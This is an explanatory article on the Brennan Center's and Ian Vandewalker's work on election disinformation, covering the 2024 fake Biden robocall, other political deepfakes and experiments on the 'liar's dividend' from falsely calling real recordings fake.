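# Ian Vandewalker on how generative AI deepfakes threaten elections

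## Who Ian Vandewalker is, and the warnings of 2023

Ian Vandewalker is an American lawyer who works on money in politics and on disinformation in US elections. He is a senior counsel and manager in the Elections and Government Program of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. According to the Brennan Center's *Ian Vandewalker* page, he has a law degree from the same school and a master's degree in philosophy from Indiana University, clerked for a federal trial judge in New York, and has testified before Congress and state legislatures.

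The Center both studies elections and campaigns to change the rules that govern them. In a filing to federal regulators, the Brennan Center (2024) described itself as nonpartisan and said it had "studied, litigated, and drafted legislative solutions" on money in politics, voting and election administration for more than 25 years. Its website says of the policies it designs that it "fights for them in Congress and the courts". Its publications on AI usually propose a law or rule, so its choice of examples deserves the same scrutiny as any advocate's.

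### The terms

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a user's instructions. A deepfake is audio, video or imagery, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. McKenzie (2023), in *Is That Real?*, gave a similar definition for University of Virginia readers and noted that people also make deepfakes for advertising and entertainment. People usually make audio deepfakes with voice cloning, which uses AI to imitate a person's voice from recorded samples.

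A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, for example by cropping, slowing or relabelling a real recording. Cheap fakes are much older than generative AI. Shortly before the 1950 midterm election, Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff joined two separate photographs and circulated the result, which seemed to show Senator Millard Tydings of Maryland talking with Earl Browder, a former leader of the American Communist Party. Sean Cooksey, then chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), retold the story in 2024 to argue that forgery was nothing new in American politics. He did so in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, which set out the FEC's reasons for not writing rules on AI.

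Disinformation is false information spread with intent to deceive, so a deepfake is not always disinformation. In March 2024, to warn its readers how good deepfakes had become, the news site Arizona Agenda published a fake video of the politician Kari Lake praising the site's work.

### The 2020 report on vote suppression

Vandewalker came to the subject through the older problem of vote suppression, which means efforts to stop or discourage eligible people from voting, including by lying about how, when or whether to vote. His report *Digital Disinformation and Vote Suppression* came out in September 2020, two months before a presidential election held during the Covid-19 pandemic. Government Technology identified him as the report's author and interviewed him for a news story about it, *Disinformation Campaigns Are Suppressing Votes, Report Finds*.

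Many of the lies that Vandewalker collected were about when to vote. In 2004, flyers in Franklin County, Ohio, listed Tuesday as the voting day for Republicans and Wednesday for Democrats. During the Texas primary of March 2020, people received robocalls (automated phone calls that play a recorded or artificial voice) with the false claim that they could vote "tomorrow". Other lies were about how or where to vote. Before the 2016 election, operatives of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company with ties to President Vladimir Putin, posed as Americans online and invited people to vote by text message, which no US state allows. During Alabama's 2017 Senate race, residents of a county whose largest city is mostly African American got text messages with false information about changes to polling places.

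Some messages relied on fear or on making voting seem pointless. Rumours that immigration officers would be at the polls in 2018 spread so widely that the immigration agency had to deny them publicly. On Election Day in 2010, the campaign manager for Bob Ehrlich, a candidate for governor of Maryland, targeted African American households with robocalls claiming that Ehrlich's opponent had already won. Prosecutors won convictions against the manager and a consultant, but only after the election.

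The case closest to a deepfake dates from August 2020. On the day of a congressional primary in Florida, some voters received a text message linking to a YouTube video that the sender falsely claimed showed a candidate announcing he was dropping out. A deceiver in 2020 had to find footage that would pass for such an announcement, but voice cloning lets a deceiver write one and generate it in the candidate's voice.

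Vandewalker also said that the people behind these schemes tend to strike in the last days before a vote, presumably because officials then have no time to rebut them. He added that the internet lets them target chosen groups anywhere in the country, whereas a flyer on a telephone pole reached only one neighbourhood. Most of the remedies in the Brennan Center report fell to election officials, who were to publicise trustworthy sources early, prepare corrections in advance, avoid repeating the lie while correcting it, and protect official websites and accounts from hackers and lookalikes. A survey by the security company McAfee had found that fewer than two in ten counties in the expected battleground states used a .gov web address, which is harder to imitate.

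This advice applies however someone makes the false message. A county clerk responds to a false polling date the same way whether a volunteer or a cloned voice read it out. Vandewalker told Government Technology that "there's no silver bullet", and divided the work among better public education about media, platforms removing falsehoods, and governments publishing true information before anyone asks. That autumn he gave journalists a webinar on recognising and reporting such lies, Election SOS's *Covering Disinformation Ahead of the 2020 Election*.

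### Who made the Center's case on AI

No article, signed comment or press quotation on AI by Vandewalker since 2023 has been found, though some may exist. The argument about AI is therefore the Center's, and the confirmed bylines belong to his colleagues and outside contributors.

The series began in June 2023 with the Brennan Center's *How AI Puts Elections at Risk and the Needed Safeguards*, by Mekela Panditharatne and Noah Giansiracusa, on the disinformation risks of the coming presidential race. In October the Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023) advised election offices and their suppliers to adopt protections that experts had been urging for over a decade. In November Lawrence Norden, who directs the Center's elections work, gave senators a written statement, *AI Insight Forum* (Norden, 2023), in which he reported more than a year of work on the question with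 technical experts and election officials. Tucker (2023), in *Generative AI in Political Advertising*, took a more even tone, describing opportunities for campaigns as well as risks. In December Daniel Weiner and Norden proposed a plan for regulation and described the early 2020s as the likely beginning of "the deepfake era in elections".

The Center also filed two formal comments with federal agencies. The first concerned a July 2023 petition from the advocacy group Public Citizen, which asked the FEC to apply its ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" to deceptive AI content. On October 16, 2023, the Brennan Center (2023) urged the FEC to agree, so that the ban would cover AI impersonations of candidates in their rivals' advertisements and in third parties' fundraising appeals. Neither the Center's summary of that comment nor Cooksey's list of the comments the FEC received includes a signatory's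 name.

The second comment went to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had proposed that broadcasters disclose AI-generated content in political advertisements. Weiner, Yasmin Abusaif and Eric Petry signed it on September 19, 2024; Vandewalker did not. They supported the proposal but argued that a label on every advertisement with any trace of AI would appear so often that it would mean nothing. They proposed requiring a label only where the manipulation would give a reasonable viewer or listener a substantially different understanding of what had happened. They also wanted the rule to cover cheap fakes made with Photoshop or dubbing software, since these can mislead just as well.

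On the same day, the FEC turned down Public Citizen's petition. Cooksey argued that the law gave the agency no power over deception in general, because the relevant ban covers only candidates and their agents who pretend to speak for a rival, and people who pretend to raise money for a candidate or party. Public Citizen had conceded that even its proposed rule would not cover advertisements by independent groups.

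### The argument from scale and cost

Everyone in this debate agrees that people lied about elections before generative AI existed. The warnings of 2023 rest on the claim that software has made convincing fakes so cheap that many more people can produce them, and in large numbers.

Convincing fakes used to require scarce skills or material. To fake a candidate's speech, a forger needed either a good impressionist or enough real recordings to cut and rearrange, plus an editor who could hide the cuts. A fake video required actors or suitable footage. A foreign operation such as the Internet Research Agency needed staff who could write like Americans. All of this took time, which is short in the last days of a campaign, when a lie does the most harm.

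Generative AI removes much of that expense. Accountable Tech (2023), another advocacy group, told the FEC in a comment that the technology had "drastically lowered the barrier to entry for anyone", from political opponents to hostile foreign actors. Weiner and Norden described tools that can synthesize audio in any person's voice and make realistic pictures of almost anyone doing anything. The audio for a fake Joe Biden robocall in January 2024 reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression*. Fluent writing has become cheap as well. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their copy, and who had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes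 Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who judged that the copy read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it.

Once a forger has cloned a voice, each additional message costs almost nothing. The forger can name a different polling place for each county, translate the message into Spanish or Vietnamese, or give one group a wrong date and another a false report of police at the polls. With the precise targeting that Vandewalker described in 2020, the forger could send each group the lie most likely to work on it.

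Variation could also help a fake escape notice. A platform that has identified one false recording can search for copies of it, but a hundred recordings with different wording are harder to match, and each may need its own correction. Each version also reaches fewer people who might report it. Automatic detection has not solved this problem. The Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, and Ahmed reports that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, including their own output.

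The argument is weakest on distribution. AI makes it much easier to produce a fake, but helps far less with getting people to see it. A robocall still needs a list of telephone numbers and a company to carry the calls, and a video still needs accounts that people follow or money for advertisements. Weiner and Norden answered that other AI tools, such as chatbots, can help spread the material. That may be right, but even thousands of automated posts might not reach any human readers.

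For this reason, it helps to separate two predictions that the warnings of 2023 often combined. The first is that people will make more fakes. The argument from cost directly supports this, and Brumfiel (2026) reported in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that AI-made campaign advertisements had become common by September 2026, though many of them only flatter the candidate who paid for them. The second is that fakes will deceive more voters. For that to happen, a fake has to reach voters, they have to believe it, no correction can reach them in time, and the belief has to change how they vote or whether they vote. Cheap production helps fakes reach voters and, where the quality is good, helps make them believable. It does little for the other steps, and a large number of fakes might even make voters more suspicious, which brings other problems.

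The Center's experts were more careful on this point than much of the public discussion. When the Associated Press asked Weiner in August 2023 how far AI would worsen election lies, he said, "To what degree? You know, I think we're still assessing," and added that he was certainly worried (Swenson, *FEC moves toward potentially regulating AI deepfakes in campaign ads*). Other forecasts went much further, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" cited in Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic Yet* (2025). Cooksey, by contrast, called the concerns mostly theoretical in 2024.

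### The fakes of 2023

Throughout 2023, advocates could point to actual deepfakes as well as theory. In Chicago's mayoral race, someone circulated a fake recording of Paul Vallas, a candidate with a reputation for supporting the police. The voice in it said that "in my day" no one would have minded if an officer had killed 17 or 18 people. Vallas lost the runoff that April. The Brennan Center cited the recording in its FCC comment as a sign that deepfakes had reached local races, but gave no evidence that it had reduced his vote.

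In the Republican presidential primary, the campaign of Florida governor Ron DeSantis released images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whom many Republicans blamed for pandemic restrictions. Forensic experts judged the images almost certainly deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Election Commission Takes Step Toward Campaign Deepfake Rules* (2023). A super PAC backing DeSantis (an independent group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) then ran a television advertisement with an AI imitation of Trump's voice. These cases show that professional campaigns were willing to use deepfakes against a rival. They give no sign that the deepfakes worked, and Trump won the nomination easily.

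The Republican National Committee's April 2023 advertisement appears on many of the same lists, but it is a weaker example of deception. The 32-second video showed an invented future in which China invades Taiwan and soldiers lock down San Francisco. It carried a small label, "Built entirely with AI imagery", according to Popular Science's *Why AI could be a big problem for the 2024 presidential election*.

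The case that worried people most was in Slovakia. Days before the September 2023 national election, a fake recording spread in which a leading candidate for prime minister seemed to plot election fraud and a rise in the price of alcohol. Michael Waldman, the Brennan Center's president, wrote the following spring that the fake may have tipped the "Slovak presidential election" (Waldman (2024), in *Fake Lake Shows Real AI Risk*). Other writers have also mistakenly called the election presidential. Slovaks were electing the parliament from which a prime minister would emerge, and they elected a president separately in 2024.

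The timing fits the pattern Vandewalker had described in 2020, in which a lie is released too late for a full rebuttal. The target's party then finished second, but that does not prove the fake recording caused the defeat. The three lawyers who signed the FCC comment wrote only that the recording "may have helped sway a close national election". To show that it did, a researcher would have to know how many undecided voters heard the recording, how many of them believed it, and how they would otherwise have voted.

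## The fake Biden robocall of January 2024

American investigators reconstructed the next well-known fake almost hour by hour from the organiser's emails, payment records and call logs. On the evening of Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered a call or played a voicemail and heard what sounded like President Joe Biden. The voice complained that Republicans were pushing Democrats and independents to take part in the Republican primary, dismissed this with Biden's pet phrase "What a bunch of malarkey", and asked listeners to "save your vote for the November election". It added that voting on Tuesday would only help Donald Trump.

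It would have been odd for Biden to give this advice, because he would have lost a vote for every supporter who followed it. The Democratic National Committee had, at his request, moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the primary calendar, and he had not put his name on the state's ballot, but his allies were campaigning for voters to write in his name.

### The people behind the call

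Steve Kramer, a political consultant whose firm specialises in getting people to vote, wrote the script. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he emailed it on Saturday morning to an acquaintance who knew AI tools, and received two versions of the audio 76 minutes later. The acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician named Paul Carpenter, had cloned Biden's voice with software from ElevenLabs.

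Kramer then sent the recording to Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays messages to lists of phone numbers. His list contained New Hampshire Democrats who had voted in the 2020 primary. He asked for about 25,000 calls, and the company placed 9,581, the last at 7:12 p.m. The number of people who listened was probably lower.

Kramer also chose the number that would appear on voters' screens. It belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party and treasurer of the group behind the write-in campaign. She knew nothing about the calls. Kramer had found her number in the group's public filings. He told investigators that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a call from someone in the state.

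Kramer had recently done work for Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman who was challenging Biden for the nomination. The Phillips campaign denied any part in the scheme, and Kramer said he had acted alone. He told Ramer (2024), in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*, that he wanted to give the country a wake-up call about AI because regulators were moving too slowly.

Some of the evidence fits that account. Kramer told investigators he had picked Sullivan partly for her media contacts and knew she would "blow it up". But on the morning after the calls, he texted Carpenter a news story about them with the comment "shhhhhhh", and later assured him that nobody could trace a call with a false caller ID. Carpenter said Kramer had also asked him to delete their emails. Kramer admitted his role only on February 26, three days after Carpenter had gone to NBC News, though he said he had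 always meant to wait until after that weekend's South Carolina primary. He may have wanted both to warn the public and to avoid the consequences. In any case, a demonstration like this works only if it fools real voters, and the FCC concluded that he had meant to deceive them.

### What it cost

The famous figures of $1 and 20 minutes come from Carpenter and cover only making the audio. He gave CNN a shorter time, "five minutes, ten tops", in an interview carried by KRDO. Kramer paid him $150 through Kramer's father. Kramer estimated that he spent about $500 in total and got $5 million worth of media coverage in return.

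If the $500 covers everything, about $350 remained for placing the 9,581 calls, or 3.7 cents each. The software fee was about a hundredth of a cent per call. At those rates, placing a million calls would cost about $36,500, while the software fee for the voice would still be $1. The total is Kramer's own estimate, so these numbers are rough, but the voice was clearly a tiny part of the bill.

Robocalls were cheap long before voice cloning, and AI added an imitation of President Biden's voice. Kramer told investigators that in polling, the AI voice of a well-known politician brings a "tremendous jump" in responses. The rest of the operation did not depend on AI, including the choice of whose phone number to spoof, which took campaign experience.

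Kramer's robocall played the same recording to everyone, but AI could also hold conversations with voters. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, described this possibility to The American Prospect soon after the New Hampshire primary. In his example, a friendly voice tells a voter that her polling place has moved, then answers her questions about it. AI could do this without the roomful of dishonest volunteers a campaign would once have needed.

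### Vote suppression and its effect

Kramer's call was vote suppression because it went to people likely to support Biden and urged them to stay at home. It gave them no reason to prefer Phillips or any other candidate. Other fakes, such as the Vallas recording in Chicago, are meant to persuade voters to think worse of a candidate.

The appeal also relied on false ideas about the voting rules. "Save your vote" implied that a person who voted in January could not vote again in November. The Conversation pointed out a second error, the suggestion that registered Democrats could vote in the Republican primary. The call stated neither falsehood outright, and its line about helping Trump could pass for opinion. In April 2024, the Brennan Center warned that some deceptive schemes go unpunished because their wording is ambiguous or because intent is hard to prove.

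The Center called the robocall the first known use of voice cloning "at significant scale" to deter Americans from voting. In an interview in Michigan Public's *AI fakes raise election risks as lawmakers and tech companies scramble*, Daniel Weiner of the Center described AI as "more of a threat amplifier" than a separate threat. The call fits the pattern in Vandewalker's 2020 report of targeted lies spread shortly before an election, but it also used a voice that the targets trusted.

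It is unknown whether the robocall kept anyone from voting. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, and no measured drop in turnout is on record. CyberScoop's *New Hampshire robocall kicks off era of AI-enabled election disinformation* (2024) called the effect on voting unclear, and The American Prospect (2026) judged that the call had "limited impact". Kramer cited Biden's victory as evidence that he had suppressed no votes, but a candidate can win easily even if some of his supporters stay home. Still, there were few enough calls that even if one in ten had kept one person from voting, the direct loss would have been fewer than 1,000 votes.

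In *‘What a bunch of malarkey’*, Swenson and Weissert (2024) report that Gail Huntley, a 73-year-old Democrat who planned to write in Biden's name, recognised his voice at once. She realised the call was a scam because the message made no sense, but at first she supposed that someone had taken his words out of context. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, rated the audio a relatively low-quality fake. It still convinced Huntley that the voice was Biden's, so a more plausible lie in the same voice, such as a change of polling place, might have deceived her.

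### The rules on AI voices

On February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. This federal law restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and callers generally need the recipient's consent before playing one to a cellphone.

The ruling was narrower than the ban many news reports described. As the Brennan Center noted, political callers could still play cloned voices to landlines without asking for consent, and Americans over 65 are the most likely to have a landline. Voters can also consent to political calls without realising it. The ruling probably changed little for a scheme like Kramer's, since the law already covered recorded messages like his. It matters more for the conversational calls that Penniman feared, in which software produces each sentence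 during the call.

In August 2026, shortly before the midterms, the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let it call cellphones with AI voices without consent. An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

### The fines, the trial and the civil suit

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids callers to display a misleading number with intent to defraud or cause harm. The Act applies whatever the caller says, so Kramer would have violated it by using Sullivan's number even with a human impressionist or no impersonation at all. Inside Global Tech (2024) noted that the agency had not accused him of violating the robocall law.

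The agency checked a sample of 3,000 calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled it because Kramer had acted deliberately and caused serious harm. It also cited his misuse of AI as a reason for a higher penalty. Kramer never contested the fine, and in June 2025 he told the Associated Press he would not pay it. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls onto the phone network, faced a proposed $2 million penalty but settled for $1 million in August 2024. It also promised stricter checks on its customers and on caller ID.

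New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted in court to organising the calls. On June 13, 2025, a jury in Belknap County acquitted him of every charge, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported.

Kramer's defence relied on the unusual status of the primary, as Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. The national party had not sanctioned the vote, so Kramer called it a meaningless straw poll to which the suppression law did not apply. His lawyers added that he had impersonated no candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. Ramer wrote that the jurors "apparently agreed", but juries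 do not give reasons for an acquittal, and some jurors may have believed his claim that he meant the call as a warning.

Kramer did lose a civil case, which the League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters had brought against him and three companies in March 2024. The companies settled, and two of them, Voice Broadcasting and its affiliate Life Corporation, acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League. Kramer never appeared, so the federal court entered a default judgment against him. It found for the plaintiffs on all four claims, under the Voting Rights Act, the robocall law and two state laws on political messages. The court also awarded damages to the three voters and permanently barred Kramer from similar robocalls in any US election, the League reported.

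### Easy to make, but how easy to catch?

Carpenter concluded that anyone could do it. "It's so scary that it's this easy to do," he told NBC News, in a story that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The evidence supports him on how easy the fake was to produce, since he filled a consultant's order in a morning, working alone on a laptop.

The more reassuring reading, that the fake collapsed within a day and the authorities needed no new law to deal with it, is largely right about the collapse. A puzzled voter phoned Sullivan at about 6:17 p.m., within minutes of the scheduled start of the calls. On Monday the attorney general told voters to disregard the message, the White House confirmed that it was fake, and Sullivan and other party officials emailed supporters to urge them to vote. Kramer was also wrong that nobody could trace the calls. FCC records show that Life Corporation identified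 him as the client in a subpoena response dated February 7, more than two weeks before Carpenter spoke up.

But the speed was due largely to Kramer's choices. He imitated the most closely watched politician in the country and directed the complaints to a party veteran who knew whom to call. He claims he did the latter partly to get attention. A forger who wanted to stay hidden would use a number nobody answers. CyberScoop also warned that smaller campaigns and election offices may lack the staff to respond in time, and that voters are less likely to notice a bad imitation of a little-known candidate.

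The claim about existing law has fared worse. The Washington Examiner's *Prosecutors busted the Biden deepfake without an AI law. That's the point*, an opinion piece from before the 2026 midterms, makes the claim in its headline. Prosecutors did charge Kramer without an AI law, but a jury acquitted him. That was the only time he defended himself; he offered no defence before the fine or the civil judgment. Existing law worked best against the phone companies, which had businesses to protect and agreed to settle.

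The acquittal is poor evidence for a special law on deepfakes, however. Nobody at the trial disputed that AI had produced the voice, and the reported legal defences concerned what counts as an election and who counts as a candidate. A deepfake law that left those terms undefined could have failed on the same facts. The Brennan Center's preferred federal bill, the Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act, instead targets knowing lies about when, where and how to vote, whatever the technology. Even under that bill, prosecutors would have had to prove that "save your vote" was a false statement about the rules and not just bad advice.

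## The liar's dividend in the 2024 campaign

In New Hampshire, a fake recording passed for a real one. Politicians can also benefit when voters mistake a real recording for a fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2018). Because the public knows that fakes exist, a person can gain by dismissing a genuine recording or report as fake.

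### How a denial works

The liar's dividend comes from convincing people that something did not happen, whereas most of the other harms Chesney and Citron listed come from deepfakes that convince people something did. They described two ways to do this. The accused can forge a recording that seems to contradict the accusation, but risks being exposed. The accused can also call the genuine recording a deepfake, which takes no software and costs nothing.

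Suppose a real video shows a candidate insulting voters. Before deepfakes, a viewer would have treated it as near-proof. Now the candidate can call it fake, and viewers who have heard that software can fake such a video may doubt it. *Deep Fakes* describes the public as "primed to doubt the authenticity of real audio and video evidence". The denial can work without fully persuading anyone, because supporters who are merely unsure can keep supporting the candidate. People also tend to accept information that pleases them, so those who already like the candidate may be inclined to believe the denial.

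A denial is easiest to keep up when the recording is the only evidence. A speech to thousands of people leaves witnesses and footage from other cameras, but a secretly recorded private meeting may leave neither. *Deep Fakes* describes a 2018 case in which someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, to show her tearing up the US Constitution. Fact-checkers could quickly expose the fake because the original, in which she tore up a shooting target, was already circulating widely. An independent copy or footage from a second camera protects a genuine recording from a false denial in the same way.

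On the day of the New Hampshire primary, the Brennan Center published Josh Goldstein and Andrew Lohn's essay *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* (2024). According to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that ran the essay series with the Brennan Center, they examined what determines how much a would-be liar expects to gain. They argued that false claims of AI fakery become more persuasive as AI-made media become more realistic and more common.

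### The Brennan Center's view

This argument, too, is the Brennan Center's rather than Vandewalker's own. The Center wrote that people were already denying true events in this way in the war between Israel and Gaza, and advised Congress to expect the same in future elections. Elsewhere it warned that corporations and other influential figures, as well as politicians, could use the tactic, though it conceded that the wider effects of deepfakes on trust and on voters are hard to measure.

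A low count of deepfakes in a campaign does not prove that the technology did no damage. A deepfake does direct harm only if it reaches and deceives voters, but a politician could benefit from falsely dismissing real evidence as a deepfake even when hardly any are circulating, provided voters have heard enough about them.

Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) recounts how Jim Fouts, an American mayor, in 2017 called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were real. Blaming AI for the liar's dividend would require evidence that deepfakes make such denials more effective than they used to be.

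### Two denials by Donald Trump

In December 2023 the Lincoln Project, a group founded by Republicans opposed to Trump, ran a television advertisement with clips of him stumbling over words and making other gaffes. Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that the group was using AI to make him look bad, but the clips were real. Chesney and Citron had predicted this kind of denial, in which a politician escapes embarrassment by blaming the technology. In March 2024 Michael Waldman of the Brennan Center wrote that Trump had "taken to decrying any video that makes him look bad as fake".

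The Lincoln Project advertisement was hard to dismiss as fake, though, because Trump had made the gaffes in front of news cameras. Anyone who doubted the clips could look up the original footage.

In August 2024 Trump made a similar claim about his opponent, Vice President Kamala Harris. After a photograph showed a large crowd greeting her plane at an airport near Detroit, he claimed that nobody had been there and that her campaign had created the crowd with AI. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had taken their own photographs (Atlantic Council, 2024). People online argued that the picture must be fake because the side of the plane did not reflect the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it.

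The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* cites this accusation as an example of the liar's dividend. Politicians usually claim the dividend by denying evidence against themselves, but Trump was denying evidence that his opponent was popular. He also said that the supposed fake was election interference and that Harris should be disqualified for it. Voters who believed this accusation of cheating would have had a reason to distrust the result if she had won, but she lost, so this was never tested.

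Both denials were easy to disprove, which limits what we can learn from them about the liar's dividend. They show that a leading candidate thought "it's AI" was worth saying, but not whether saying it gained him any support. Researchers can study that more easily in an experiment.

### What the experiments found

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with a total of 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. None of the four was still in office or running for it. In two experiments, some participants watched a video of the remark while others read a transcript, and in the other three everyone read text.

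The researchers then varied the politician's response. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response, while others saw the politician falsely claim that the story or video was fake. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and the other blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters. Participants then rated on five-point scales whether they would support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them and donate money. The politicians had not made these statements, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

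The table gives the gain in support, compared with no response, in the two experiments that used both text and video. Gains are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The researchers cite a convention in which 0.1 is a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| The false claim | Text, Feb. 2021 | Text, Nov. 2022 | Video, Feb. 2021 | Video, Nov. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
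| Stressed uncertainty about what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | no significant gain | no significant gain |
| Blamed opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | no significant gain | 0.14 |

When a scandal was reported in text, a single statement could substantially increase support for the politician. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim that the story was fake. Across all the text experiments, such claims also won over some people from the opposing party, though the claim that blamed the politician's opponents had a larger effect within the politician's own party (0.28 standard deviations, against 0.17 in the opposing party).

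Denying a video mostly failed, with a significant gain for the politician in only one of four comparisons. People may find it harder to doubt what they have watched than what they have read. But the researchers note that different wording may explain part of the gap. The politician called the text story false but called the video a deepfake, which requires the audience to accept that somebody deliberately made one.

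### How well the theory fits

These results support part of Chesney and Citron's theory. Lying about a true scandal helped politicians, but it helped most against written reports, which people could dismiss as "fake news" before anyone had heard of deepfakes. The evidence for a liar's dividend is weakest for video, the medium that deepfake warnings stress most.

The experiments also do not establish how much more a politician gains from falsely claiming misinformation than from simply denying a scandal. One experiment compared three responses to a scandal reported in text: a false claim of misinformation, a plain denial and an apology. The claim of misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues accept that the dividend may be no larger than the benefit politicians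 have always gained from lying. They add that plain denials may also work better now that people expect fakes. Testing these explanations would require comparable data from before deepfakes, which the study does not have.

Why the lies worked is also unclear. When the researchers asked directly whether the politician had made the remark, 44% of those who saw no response believed it, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a false claim. Three earlier or parallel experiments that used a vaguer question found no significant change in belief. Some people may have rewarded the politician for fighting back even though they thought the story was true.

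The experiments also do not settle how large the effect would be in a campaign. Participants saw the denial immediately after the scandal, which may exaggerate its effect, since real denials can come days later. But a politician with current supporters and friendly media might benefit more from a denial than someone who had left politics.

The most important limitation is that the last experiment ended in November 2022, just before generative AI became widely popular, and video fakes have improved greatly since. The only significant result for video came in that last round, which might be an early sign of change. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022. But the last round also took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling was strong, and drew its participants from a different survey company. Any of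 these differences could explain the result.

By 2026 the public had more reason to doubt video. In a September 2025 Pew Research Center study, more than half of Americans were not confident they could detect AI-generated content (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2026). Hany Farid, the forensics expert who examined the Biden robocall, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake (CBS News, *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, 2026). Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that Americans are losing faith in institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026).

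These figures make it plausible that denying a video works better now than in 2022, but they do not show it. Participants in the experiments were already distrustful: in the groups that saw no denial, only 23% to 33% said they trusted the media. Most of the false claims about video failed anyway. A person can doubt online content in general and still believe a particular clip. Repeating the video experiment with people who have lived with today's fakes would be a better test.

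The experiments tested only text and video, which may be a more serious gap because the best-known election fakes, including the Biden robocall and the Slovak recording, were audio only. A leaked recording of a private conversation often has no second source. In a 2024 article for Brookings, the experimenters noted that experts have sometimes been unable to determine whether a recording was fake. A politician may therefore be able to deny a genuine audio recording more convincingly than a genuine video.

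### Whether warnings make it worse

Chesney and Citron wrote in *Deep Fakes* that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes". If so, every warning about deepfakes, including the Brennan Center's, helps liars a little.

Experimental evidence supports this worry. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022), whose work Schiff and colleagues cite, found that telling people about deepfakes did not help them spot manipulated videos but made them more likely to think what they watched was fake, even when the videos were real. Biometric Update, a trade publication, likewise reports that public awareness of deepfakes has not made people reliably good at detecting them. A warning that makes people suspicious without helping them tell real from fake is most useful to someone who wants to deny a real recording.

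The Harris photograph shows how this can happen. The public had heard for months that AI would bring a surge of deception, as the Atlantic Council observed. People cited missing reflections, a familiar check for suspicious pictures, as proof that the genuine photograph was fake.

Still, saying nothing about deepfakes would leave voters unprepared for ones like the New Hampshire call, and liars would dismiss real recordings as fake anyway. It is probably better to warn voters and also give them a way to check a recording.

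### Replies to the problem

There is some direct evidence that fact-checking helps. In one of the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, some participants saw a fact-check rejecting the politician's false claim immediately after reading it. The gain in support, only 0.08 standard deviations in that experiment, fell to almost nothing. The original gain was of borderline significance, so the result is encouraging but not firm. In a real campaign, the fact-check would also come later, and many people would not see it.

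Verified official channels are another answer, and the closest to Vandewalker's 2020 advice that election officials should publicise trustworthy sources before a lie appears. The Center has since worked to prepare officials for AI through a tabletop exercise with Arizona's secretary of state and a guide, *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024). If someone claims a genuine notice about polling hours is fake, voters can check it against the county's website. But official channels cover only what officials choose to publish, so voters cannot use them to authenticate a leaked tape of a candidate, who has good reason not to confirm it.

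Provenance records could help when someone falsely dismisses a genuine recording as a deepfake. These digital records, attached to a file, show what device or program made it and how anyone has edited it since. Legislators have concentrated on marking AI content. California, for example, now requires AI-generated images to carry digital labels. Ahmed (2026) found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots do not look for these labels. Even if they did, a missing label would not prove that an image was real, because a forger could use a tool that adds no label. To rebut a false denial, a genuine recording needs its own provenance record from the moment of filming.

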